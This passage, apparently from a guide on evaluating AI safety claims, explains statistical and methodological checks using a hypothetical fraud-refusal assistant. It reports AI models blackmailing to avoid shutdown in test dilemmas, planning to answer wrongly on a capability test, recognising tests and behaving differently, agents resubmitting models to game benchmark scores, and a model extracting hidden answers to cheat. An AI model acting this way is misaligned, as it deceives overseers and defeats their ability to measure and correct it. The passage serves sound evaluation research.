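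Sensitivities this low do occur. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated judges with human labels. The three that were general-purpose chat models found between 6% and 65% of the successful attacks. The fourth, a classifier trained for the task, found 97%, but about one in six of its flags was a false alarm.

A judge's errors can also depend on which model's answers it reads. Fiedler had language models judge two small models' answers to exam questions in several subjects. He measured a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. On biology, one judge scored 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. When he corrected a biology comparison using one set of error rates for both models, the result showed a difference in the wrong direction with high confidence. A before-and-after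 test should therefore include labelled answers from both versions, even though this costs more.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested safety judges on harder material. It attacked four open models with five methods and kept the answers that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. People labelled 6,642 of these and considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) On a balanced selection of the labelled answers, other safety judges did only slightly better than chance on average, and their accuracy varied with the model, the attack and the topic.

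The title exaggerates the problem for ordinary tests. The researchers left out every answer that the first judge had considered safe, so their sample excludes plain refusals that any judge would classify correctly, and it can't show how many harmful answers the first judge missed. But it does show that many reported successes may be false alarms, especially if an attack makes thousands of tries and keeps the answer that the judge rates as most harmful. If a judge has a specificity of 98% and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among just ten harmless answers is 18%.

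### The best of ten interventions

Suppose a developer tests ten variants of refusal training separately and announces the best result. Every variant truly reduces violations by 30%, and each measurement has a standard error of 10 percentage points. (With 1,000 prompts per version and a starting violation rate of 8%, the standard error would be about 12.) The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the best variant will appear to reduce violations by about 45%, with the extra 15 percentage points due to luck.

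The developer may have measured everything honestly and still report a gain one and a half times the true one. With two variants the winner would appear to achieve about 36%, and with a hundred about 55%. The evaluator therefore needs to know how many variants the developer tried.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies this bias, known as the winner's curse, in experiments of the kind that websites use to choose between designs. It distinguishes between choosing a variant and predicting how well it will perform. Taking the variant with the highest measured result is a good way to choose, because if the variants are equally good it doesn't matter which one wins, but that result is a poor prediction of performance when the variants are similar. In simulations with similar variants, cross-fitting was best at removing the bias. This method picks the winner with one part of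 the data, measures it with another, then swaps the parts and combines the results. When one variant was much better than the rest, luck had little effect on which one won, and the uncorrected result was the most accurate.

A safety evaluator can often more simply ask the developer to retest the winner on fresh prompts. In the example, the retest would give 30% on average. The retest must be done only once, because repeating it until the result looks good brings the bias back. If a retest is impossible, the evaluator can adjust the measured gain towards what such training usually achieves.

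### Clean results for rare harms

Refusal training still leaves the fraud assistant with a 2% violation rate, so a test of 1,000 prompts will find some violations. For rarer harms, testers may find none, and the usual formula for an interval around a single rate then gives a misleading result. Because it estimates uncertainty from the observed rate, a model that refuses 30 dangerous requests out of 30 gets an interval of 0% to 0% for the violation rate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against using this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time in the paper's simulations. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which puts the violation rate after 30 refusals out of 30 between 0% and about 11%.

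An upper limit on the harm rate does not measure how strongly a test that finds no harm favours the safer of two possible rates. Suppose a model used to produce dangerous output in response to 0.1% of prompts, and the developer claims to have cut this to 0.05%. If prompts are independent and the harm rate is p, the probability of seeing no harm in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 520 prompts, the size of the widely used benchmark AdvBench, this probability is 59% if the rate is still 0.1% and 77% if it is 0.05%.

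Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a result is if the system is unsafe than if it is safe:

((1 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.0005))⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77.

A ratio of 1 would be no evidence. An evaluator who started with even odds that the developer had achieved the reduction would now put the probability of failure at 44%, down from 50%.

Kaur, who derives this result, argues that it doesn't make benchmarks useless. If the question is whether the rate is 1% or 0.5%, a clean result on 138 prompts is enough to halve the odds that the system is unsafe, and 520 prompts reduce them by a factor of about 14. The number of prompts required is roughly inversely proportional to the harm rate:

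| Rates to tell apart | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% or 0.0005% | 138,629 | 460,514 |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, so for harms as rare as one in 10,000 prompts, finding no harm on any one of them is almost no evidence that an intervention halved the rate. Developers can still report an upper limit on the rate. If a test of 520 independent prompts finds no harm, they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.57% on prompts of the same kind. This is more informative than reporting only that the test found no harmful output.

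All these numbers depend on the prompts being approximately independent and the judge making no errors. If the 520 prompts had a design effect of 2.8, like the fraud developer's, they would be equivalent to about 186 independent ones, and the likelihood ratio would rise from 0.77 to about 0.91. Kaur warns that such adjustments are only approximate for rare events, but grouping always weakens the evidence from a clean result. A judge that misses violations also weakens it. With independent prompts and a judge sensitivity of 80%, the ratio would be 0.81.

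Better attacks provide evidence about rare harms more efficiently than more prompts do. If a team of skilled attackers would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one, their failure gives a likelihood ratio (unsafe to safe) of 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.11. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses to provide as much evidence, assuming harmful response rates of 0.1% for the unsafe model and 0.05% for the safe one. The difference between the attackers' two success rates matters more than a high success rate. If they would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 85% of the time against a safe one, their failure gives a ratio of only 0.67.

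Kaur invented these success rates for illustration, and real ones are hard to obtain. To estimate the first, developers have to let the attackers try a model known to be unsafe. Developers also have to count a whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains hundreds of prompts, because attackers learn from each answer before sending the next prompt.

### When "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

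Small tests are also likely to miss real improvements. Kaur calculates that if an intervention halves a harm rate of 1%, a test with 520 prompts per version has only about a 23% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Raising this chance, called the test's power, to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per version. With the smaller test, an evaluator who treats every non-significant result as a failure would reject most interventions that work this well.

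The same mistake can make a danger look smaller than it is. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven of the participants could use the internet and the leading models of summer 2025, with the models' safety classifiers switched off, while the other 76 had only the internet.

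The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with access to the models did this (5.2%), compared with five without access (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but nine successes are far too few to show that the models had no effect. The risk ratio was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have reduced the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

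To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to the language models made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect was positive. They chose this analysis after the completion rates turned out to be low, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. But it uses more of the data than a comparison based only on the nine people who finished the core tasks.

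The researchers acknowledge that the trial was too small. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks.

A developer therefore could not cite the trial as proof that its model needs no safeguards against biological misuse. To support a claim of "no important effect", researchers should decide before the trial how large an effect would matter, and then check whether the interval excludes it. The combined estimate would be reassuring about the models of mid-2025 if they had set that threshold at a threefold increase, but not if they had set it at a doubling.

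## Checking whether the intervention changed the behaviour or only the test result

The fraud developer's gain of 75% is too large to be chance, and people who read the answers can confirm that the judge did not invent it. But the assistant might refuse the prompts in the company's pool and still help real scammers almost as often as before. A better score can overstate what an intervention did for at least four reasons:

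| Why the score improved | Typical sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trained on material like the test | The gain shrinks on prompts that look different | Fresh tests that the training team has never seen |
| The developer chose the released version by its test score | Many versions took the same test | A final test that played no part in the choice |
| The model recognises tests | It behaves worse when a prompt looks like real use | Tests that resemble real use, and evidence from inside the model |
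| The score rises with general capability | New models improve even without the intervention | Comparison at equal capability |

### Training on material like the test

Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes took extreme actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. To fix this, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an assistant behaved well. The average rate of misbehaviour in three test scenarios fell from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when more of the example answers discussed the ethical reasons, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But misbehaviour did not fall on separate automated audits, which did not resemble the training examples.

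Training on three million tokens (word fragments) of conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma improved the test result as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. These conversations look quite different from the test, where the model faces the dilemma itself and can act on it. The model trained on them also did better on a broad automated assessment.

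Anthropic used the test-like dilemmas in training Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of its released models. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmails anyone in the test, but it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models differ in other ways.

Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like material can make a fault harder to detect without removing much of it. They still consider it sensible for narrow problems, such as one specific jailbreak. The fraud developer can likewise train on some prompts from its pool and test on others if it claims only that the assistant refuses plain requests like those in the pool. If it claims to protect people from scams, the evaluator needs prompts from a different source, which the training team should not see until it has finished training.

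Even fresh prompts can miss a fault if they differ too much from the training data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that learned broadly harmful behaviour from examples of insecure computer code. Mixing in harmless data seemed to solve the problem when the models were tested on standard questions. But models trained on a mix with only 5% insecure code still misbehaved when asked to format their answers as Python strings, which resembled the code in their training. An evaluator who knows what was in the training data can write tests that imitate the most worrying parts of it.

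Knowing how the intervention works also helps testers check how well it resists attack. Published defences have often lost much of their measured effect when testers adapted attacks to them.

### Choosing a version by its test scores

A developer can fit a model to a test without training on anything like it, by trying dozens of versions and releasing the one that scores best. Retesting that version on fresh prompts from the same pool removes the effect of luck, but the version may also have scored well because of a habit that is useless elsewhere. For example, it might refuse any message that names a bank, and most prompts in the pool might name one. It would then score well on the fresh prompts too, and only a different kind of test would show how little the habit helps.

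In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for high benchmark scores. The study covered ten faults, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways of training a small open model. They trained it for about half an hour at a time, received its scores on three to five benchmarks, and repeated this for up to 48 hours.

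Each benchmark's score was the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed. On a pass/fail test, this equals the relative reduction in failures. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any benchmark does not improve. They knew the benchmarks' names but could not see the test questions.

The researchers also kept one benchmark per fault secret, and it had to test the same mechanism in a different setting. For example, lying under pressure and lying on instruction are different mechanisms, so a test of one gives little evidence of whether training against the other has generalised. For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark.

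Chen and colleagues then used the secret benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer an independent test of the ones they chose. They tested those with Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents scenarios and a judge scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The chosen methods reduced misbehaviour in almost every audit, and did so again on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the training changed more than the benchmark scores.

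The result depended on using several benchmarks. When a team of agents worked on prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model processes) with only one benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). Three larger teams each optimised for a single benchmark of harmful requests, and their winning methods made almost no difference on average to results on benchmarks the teams had not seen.

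Even when methods are ranked on several benchmarks, the highest scores may bring little further improvement in behaviour. Chen and colleagues audited four of the methods for reducing deception, using a scale on which lower scores are safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method scored 5.4, and the top-ranked method scored 5.7, which is statistically indistinguishable from 5.4. A method near the bottom of the ranking had slightly improved the benchmark scores but scored 8.1 on the audit, worse than no training. The researchers tested only four methods for each of two faults, and they leave open whether the benefit levels off.

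A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping that chance would raise its score. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but they acknowledge that the best of roughly 150 scores is biased upwards. This matters when they compare the agents with 28 human researchers, who could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

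### What the model lost in exchange

A model can look safer because it has become less useful. Chen and colleagues therefore rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's score on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. All ten winning methods still lowered the instruction-following score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. They passed because each test had only 200 to 300 questions, too few to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. The check ruled out a collapse in ability, but not smaller losses that a user might well notice.

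In two longer runs, agents worked on ten faults at once in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. The researchers added checks for gibberish, which a judge would consider harmless, and for refusals of harmless requests. On the smaller model, the highest-scoring version reached 48 but failed because it refused too many harmless requests, as did 69 of the 73 rejected versions. The best version that passed every check scored 21.6. The fraud developer should likewise test whether its assistant still helps people who want to recognise a scam or write an ordinary letter to their bank.

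These longer runs used Petri to guide the search, so their Petri scores are no longer an independent test. The same problem affects the study's most striking result, in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and tried more than 50 solutions against Petri. The best solution scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full safety training. But that solution was selected for its Petri score, so a new test might show a larger gap.

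The study also covers only faults that people already know how to test for. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much safety research lacks such tests, and that automating it could produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor agents notice.

### When a model recognises the test

A system can adapt to tests without planning to. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) recall an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. The researchers wanted to avoid organisms that replicated quickly, so they checked replication rates during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly in all others.

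A language model may recognise that a prompt looks artificial and reason about what the tester wants. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce a test in which Claude 3.7 read that a high biology score would prevent its release. It planned to give some wrong answers, then considered that the test might really be of its ethics, and submitted the correct ones. The suspicion made it more honest in this case, but the tester learned little about how it would have answered without that suspicion.

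To show how much evaluation awareness can matter, Kovařík and colleagues imagine a coding assistant that is equally likely to be well-intentioned or harmful. If a harmful assistant inserts a security hole in 1% of its tasks, whatever the circumstances, the probability that it passes 1,000 tests is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. A clean result therefore cuts the odds that the assistant is harmful from even to less than 1 in 20,000. If a harmful assistant instead recognises every test and behaves well, both kinds of assistant are certain to pass, so the odds stay even.

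Evaluators will usually be unsure which of these cases applies. If there is a 10% chance that a harmful assistant would recognise every test, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.00004 ≈ 0.1.

The evaluator could run a million tests instead of 1,000 and the ratio would still be about 0.1. To get stronger evidence, they have to make the model less likely to recognise the tests.

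Traditional tests are currently easy to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. In every group of traditional tests, the copy classified at least 98.9% of the records as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious features such as exam-style questions.

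One of these groups was the test suite from a study published in September 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety-testing organisation. The study was about training against scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. Another tested for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. In these two groups, GPT-5.2 reasoned about the oversight process in 62% to 76% of runs, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. It explicitly considered that it might be in a safety test in 1.2% to 27% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

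Covert behaviour may fall on a suite like this only because the training made the model more alert to tests, which is Karnofsky's Armstrong problem. An evaluator should measure the model's awareness of being tested before and after the training, and check whether covert behaviour also falls in runs where the model shows no sign of that awareness.

*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that models refused requests more often when they voiced a suspicion of being tested. The suspicion may not have caused the refusals, since an obviously harmful request could prompt both. The paper also distinguishes suspicions of a safety test from suspicions of a capabilities test. If only the latter become less common, the total still falls, so a developer that reports only the total may hide that models suspect safety tests as often as before.

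### Tests that resemble real use

Williams and colleagues make tests more realistic by reusing real conversations. They cut off a conversation with an earlier model after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next answer. On all three of their measures of awareness, GPT-5.2's rates in these simulations were within a factor of 2.6 of its rates in real use.

Agents are harder to simulate, since they may read files, run programs or send data over a network. Letting an untested model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another model to imitate the tools' responses. They showed a judge model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. At first, the judge picked the simulation as real 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had access to the original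 records, a copy of the code, a database of past responses and read-only network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% that a perfect imitation would achieve.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) similarly has a judge compare Petri's invented scenarios with transcripts of real use. Evaluators can use such comparisons to check a test's realism before they rely on its results, although the model being tested may notice clues that the judge misses.

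### Evidence from inside the model

A model can recognise a test without writing this down. According to the LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, researchers examining the internals of Anthropic's Claude Mythos found that it recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without any sign of this in its reasoning. In their longer runs, Chen and colleagues rejected versions that showed more awareness of tests than the untrained model, but their measure depended on what the model wrote, so it would have missed this kind of recognition.

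Researchers can use a probe to look for signs that a model recognises a test without saying so. A probe is a simple classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a prompt. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts in all six open models examined. Given one prompt of each kind, the best probe for each model would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time. The models therefore contain information that separates the two kinds of prompt, but they may not use it, and a probe may partly detect differences in format or topic.

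Steering goes further by changing the model's internal numbers and observing how its behaviour changes. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model that researchers trained to add type hints, a kind of annotation in Python code, more often when it saw cues that it was in a test. Steering the model could suppress this habit even when a cue was present. The researchers derived the steering direction from the model as it was before this training, so the method might also work when evaluators don't know exactly what a model learned.

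The fraud evaluator could repeat the developer's test while steering the model to suppress its recognition of the test. Suppose the old assistant's violation rate stays at 8% but the new one's rises from 2% to 6%. The reduction in violations would fall from 75% to 25%, which would suggest that most of the original reduction depended on recognising the test. The evaluator would also have to steer the model in random directions with the same strength, because any disturbance might weaken its refusals. If the reduction persists under steering, that is reassuring only if the evaluator has shown that the steering suppresses recognition in this model.

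Different methods can also measure different kinds of evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which studied 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind was measured. A developer that reports "no evaluation awareness" should therefore explain whether it asked the model directly, searched its reasoning or examined its internal workings. As a preventive measure, *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* proposes limiting how much models learn about evaluations during training.

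### Safety scores that follow capability

Suppose the fraud developer added its new refusal training when it moved to a more capable model. The new model might recognise disguised scams better and refuse more of them even without the training. If its violation rate without the training would have been 6%, the training reduced violations from 6% to 2%, or by 67% rather than 75%. The assistant's behaviour did improve by the full 75%, but the developer can't expect the training alone to achieve the same on another model.

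In 2024, Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety made this problem known as "safetywashing". According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), their audit compared safety claims with the evidence behind them across many benchmarks. It showed that apparent progress on safety can be hard to separate from progress in general capability.

Later work suggests that the overlap depends on the benchmark and on how it is scored. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model has to decide whether an agent's recorded actions were unsafe. When the researchers scored the models by their average accuracy on safe and unsafe records, the ranking correlated strongly with general knowledge (0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement). When they counted only how often a model correctly recognised safe records, the correlation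 fell to 0.16.

R-Judge's official score can also reward a model for calling every record unsafe. The score combines the share of unsafe records that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Because about 53% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69. It outscores five of the 21 models, all of which can tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. Evaluators can catch this kind of flaw by calculating the score of a trivial strategy before they look at any model's results.

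Low capability can also look like safety. Another of the benchmarks, AgentHarm, gives a higher safety score to a model that completes less of a harmful task, whether it refuses or fails. Of 18 models, the small Llama 3.1 8B had the highest safety score but the second-lowest score on difficult science questions. Low capability can't explain the whole ranking, because the only model with a lower science score, Mistral Nemo, had one of the lowest safety scores. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test, so both seem to measure some willingness to comply with harmful requests.

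Adjustments of this kind need many models. Among the first seven that Wang and colleagues tested, those with better AgentHarm scores tended to be worse at recognising safe records on R-Judge (a correlation of −0.64). Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A developer with only a few past releases therefore can't reliably estimate how much of a gain is due to capability. It would do better to train two copies of the same model, one with the intervention and one without, and check that they perform equally well on harmless tasks.

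A gain may be specific to one benchmark even when the models compared are equally capable. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models. Benchmarks of the same capability mostly agreed, while those labelled as measuring refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often disagreed. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a gain on one refusal benchmark would appear on another. The paper doesn't treat the disagreement as proof of poor design, since a concept such as bias may have several parts.

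### A transfer factor for the fraud assistant

After these checks, the evaluator still has to estimate how much of the measured gain would persist in real use. The transfer factor expresses this as a single number:

transfer factor = gain in real use / gain in tests.

Suppose the evaluator chooses 0.7 for the fraud assistant, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 0.9. The 75% gain in the test then corresponds to a gain of about 53% in real use, with a range of 38% to 68%.

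The evaluator could calculate such a figure using the method of Williams and colleagues. Suppose the developer draws 3,000 recent conversations in which users asked for help with a scam, and has both versions of the assistant write the next answer. People find violations in 150 of the old version's answers (5%) and 71 of the new version's (2.4%). The gain is 53%, and 53 / 75 ≈ 0.7. Allowing for chance errors in both gains, the 95% interval is roughly 0.5 to 0.9.

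This interval does not cover errors in the simulation. Williams and colleagues compared predicted and actual rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour across three releases of GPT-5 models. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

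If a simulation understates both versions' violation rates by the same factor, the errors cancel and the gain is still correct. But if it measures the old fraud assistant's rate correctly and detects only half of the new one's violations, the true fall is from 5% to 4.7%. The gain would be about 5% and the transfer factor 0.07.

The predicted and actual rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but a forecaster who expected no change would also get a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 8. These kinds matter most for judging an intervention, since the developer is claiming a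 large change.

A staged release would give a more direct estimate. The developer could leave a random group of users on the old version for a few weeks and compare their violation rate with that of users on the new version. This would also show what happens when scammers rephrase a refused request, which a simulation of single answers cannot show.

Without data from real use, the evaluator might compare results on the developer's test with results on new ones. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with a single prompt-injection benchmark, the transfer factors to the other two benchmarks were 0.03 and −0.17. Real use might differ from all three, but these figures show why 0.7 would be a poor default for an intervention that the developer optimised for one test.

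Developers could set better defaults from past releases if they recorded the gain they predicted and the gain they later observed, but they rarely have suitable data. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) notes that companies monitor clicks, retention and completed tasks, and that such data does not validate the safety claims they base on benchmarks. The fraud developer would have to start counting violations in real conversations before it releases the new version, because it may not be able to measure the old one under the same conditions afterwards.

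## Judging evidence that outsiders cannot check

Each check described so far requires someone to read the prompts, rerun both versions of the assistant or look inside the model. Suppose a bank is considering buying the fraud assistant and asks its own evaluator to judge the claimed gain of 75%. The developer has deleted the old version, keeps its prompts secret because scammers could learn from them, and won't show outsiders its users' conversations.

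### A ladder of evidence

The bank can still ask for better evidence than a figure in a sales presentation. From weakest to strongest, it might get:

| Evidence | What it rules out | What can still be wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare statement: "violations fell by 75%" | Almost nothing | Anything | Very little, unless someone exposes a false claim |
| Described method: the source of the prompts, the judge, the baseline, the number of tries | Faults in the design, such as a missing baseline | The developer may not have followed its description | Staff time, and attackers may learn from the description |
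| Shared data: prompts, answers and labels | Miscounting and most errors by the judge | Missing runs, altered records, training on the prompts | Loss of privacy and of secret prompts |
| Witnessed test: the bank's staff watch the developer run it | Invented or discarded results | The developer may have chosen prompts that suit its model | Time and secure facilities on both sides |
| Independent repetition: the bank runs its own test | Errors in the developer's set-up and, if the prompts are new, training on the test | The model may recognise this test too | Access, computing power and expertise |

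If the developer shares its data, the bank can check the labels by reading a small sample. Suppose the training achieved nothing, and the developer hid 60 of 80 violations among the 980 answers it labelled harmless. If the bank reads 50 of those answers at random, it has a 96% chance of finding at least one violation and will find three on average. One could be an honest mistake by the judge, but three would be hard to explain that way. A witnessed test is stronger evidence, because reading answers doesn't help if the developer deleted the runs that went badly.

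Because the old version is gone, the bank can repeat only half of the test. It might confirm that the new assistant has a violation rate of 2%, but it would have to take the developer's word for the old version's 8%.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes that repeating a test may require a nearly identical model and complete records of the original procedure, which are often difficult to get. Assessors therefore tend to rerun only tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Reviewing the method on paper takes less work, but it can't catch mistakes that appear only when someone runs the test.

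An independent test can also be too imprecise to settle the question. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tried to measure the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a human expert. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR got about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considered none of these figures robust. METR relied instead on the general trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

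Nobody can repeat last year's incidents to test an incident-reporting procedure, but an evaluator can read the written procedure and a random sample of case files, then interview staff. A drill is the closest thing to a witnessed test. An employee reports an invented incident, and the evaluator tracks how far the report gets. A successful drill shows that the procedure can work, but not that employees use it when a report might delay a release.

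### METR's review of a staff survey

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. One concern is that a model able to do AI research by itself could greatly accelerate AI progress. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. On the crucial question, Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

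METR published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* in May 2026. METR had seen the survey questions, a summary of the follow-up conversations and some other unpublished material. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had believed the chance was 45%, which is not very low, they would all have chosen that answer. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

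The wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey's title referred to ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy, and its opening line told employees that their answers would be a main input into the decision to rule that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this could lead people to understate what the model could do.

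Five employees had initially given a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to suspect strong pressure, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But following up only the less reassuring answers can bias a survey even if everyone is honest. If one in five people misread the question, Anthropic would correct about one error among these five employees and leave about two uncorrected among the other eleven.

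One of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. METR considered this inaccurate. Fifteen people had put the chance below 50% and one had not given a direct answer. The missing answer mattered because Anthropic had claimed that nobody disagreed, though it would hardly have affected an average.

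METR rated the small sample only a minor problem. It was more worried that employees can't judge such questions well, in which case a larger survey would repeat the error. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools made them faster.

Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. If AI systems did all the engineering and experiments while people chose the research direction, AI progress could speed up dramatically without any model fully replacing a researcher. Anthropic also assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR found this plausible but wanted an explicit argument for it.

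METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. In a summary of its original review, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

Like METR, an evaluator can judge separately whether the conclusion is true and whether the developer's evidence supports it. The second judgement matters for the next model. METR's reasons for accepting the conclusion don't carry over to Claude Mythos Preview, which its review explicitly excludes. A developer deciding whether to release a model also cannot yet point to months of safe public use. METR had relied on such evidence before. In its March review of Anthropic's argument about sabotage by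 Opus 4.6, METR (2026) said it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents.

### Answers that nobody can verify

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, the results could have been misleading for reasons only OpenAI would know. For example, training might have taught the model to hide its reasoning. METR therefore asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist", and according to the *Progress Report*, the answers increased METR's confidence in the results. The exact wording is not public. Lucas Sato of METR said in a comment on the forum LessWrong that METR had redacted it and that none of the redactions affected its conclusions.

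METR's later evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, shows how the method works. A table lists each of METR's assumptions beside OpenAI's assertions. METR assumed, for instance, that training had given the model no incentive to mislead its testers. OpenAI asserted that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR also needed to know that its results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers had seen. OpenAI said it knew of no evidence directly contradicting them and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR states that it did not verify these assertions and assumed they were true.

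Such answers are still bare statements, but the evaluator chooses the questions, so the developer can't skip an awkward subject without visibly declining to answer. If an answer later turns out to be false, readers can see which conclusions depended on it. METR could partly check some of the answers by reading the model's reasoning during the tests, and it found no evidence that the model was deliberately underperforming.

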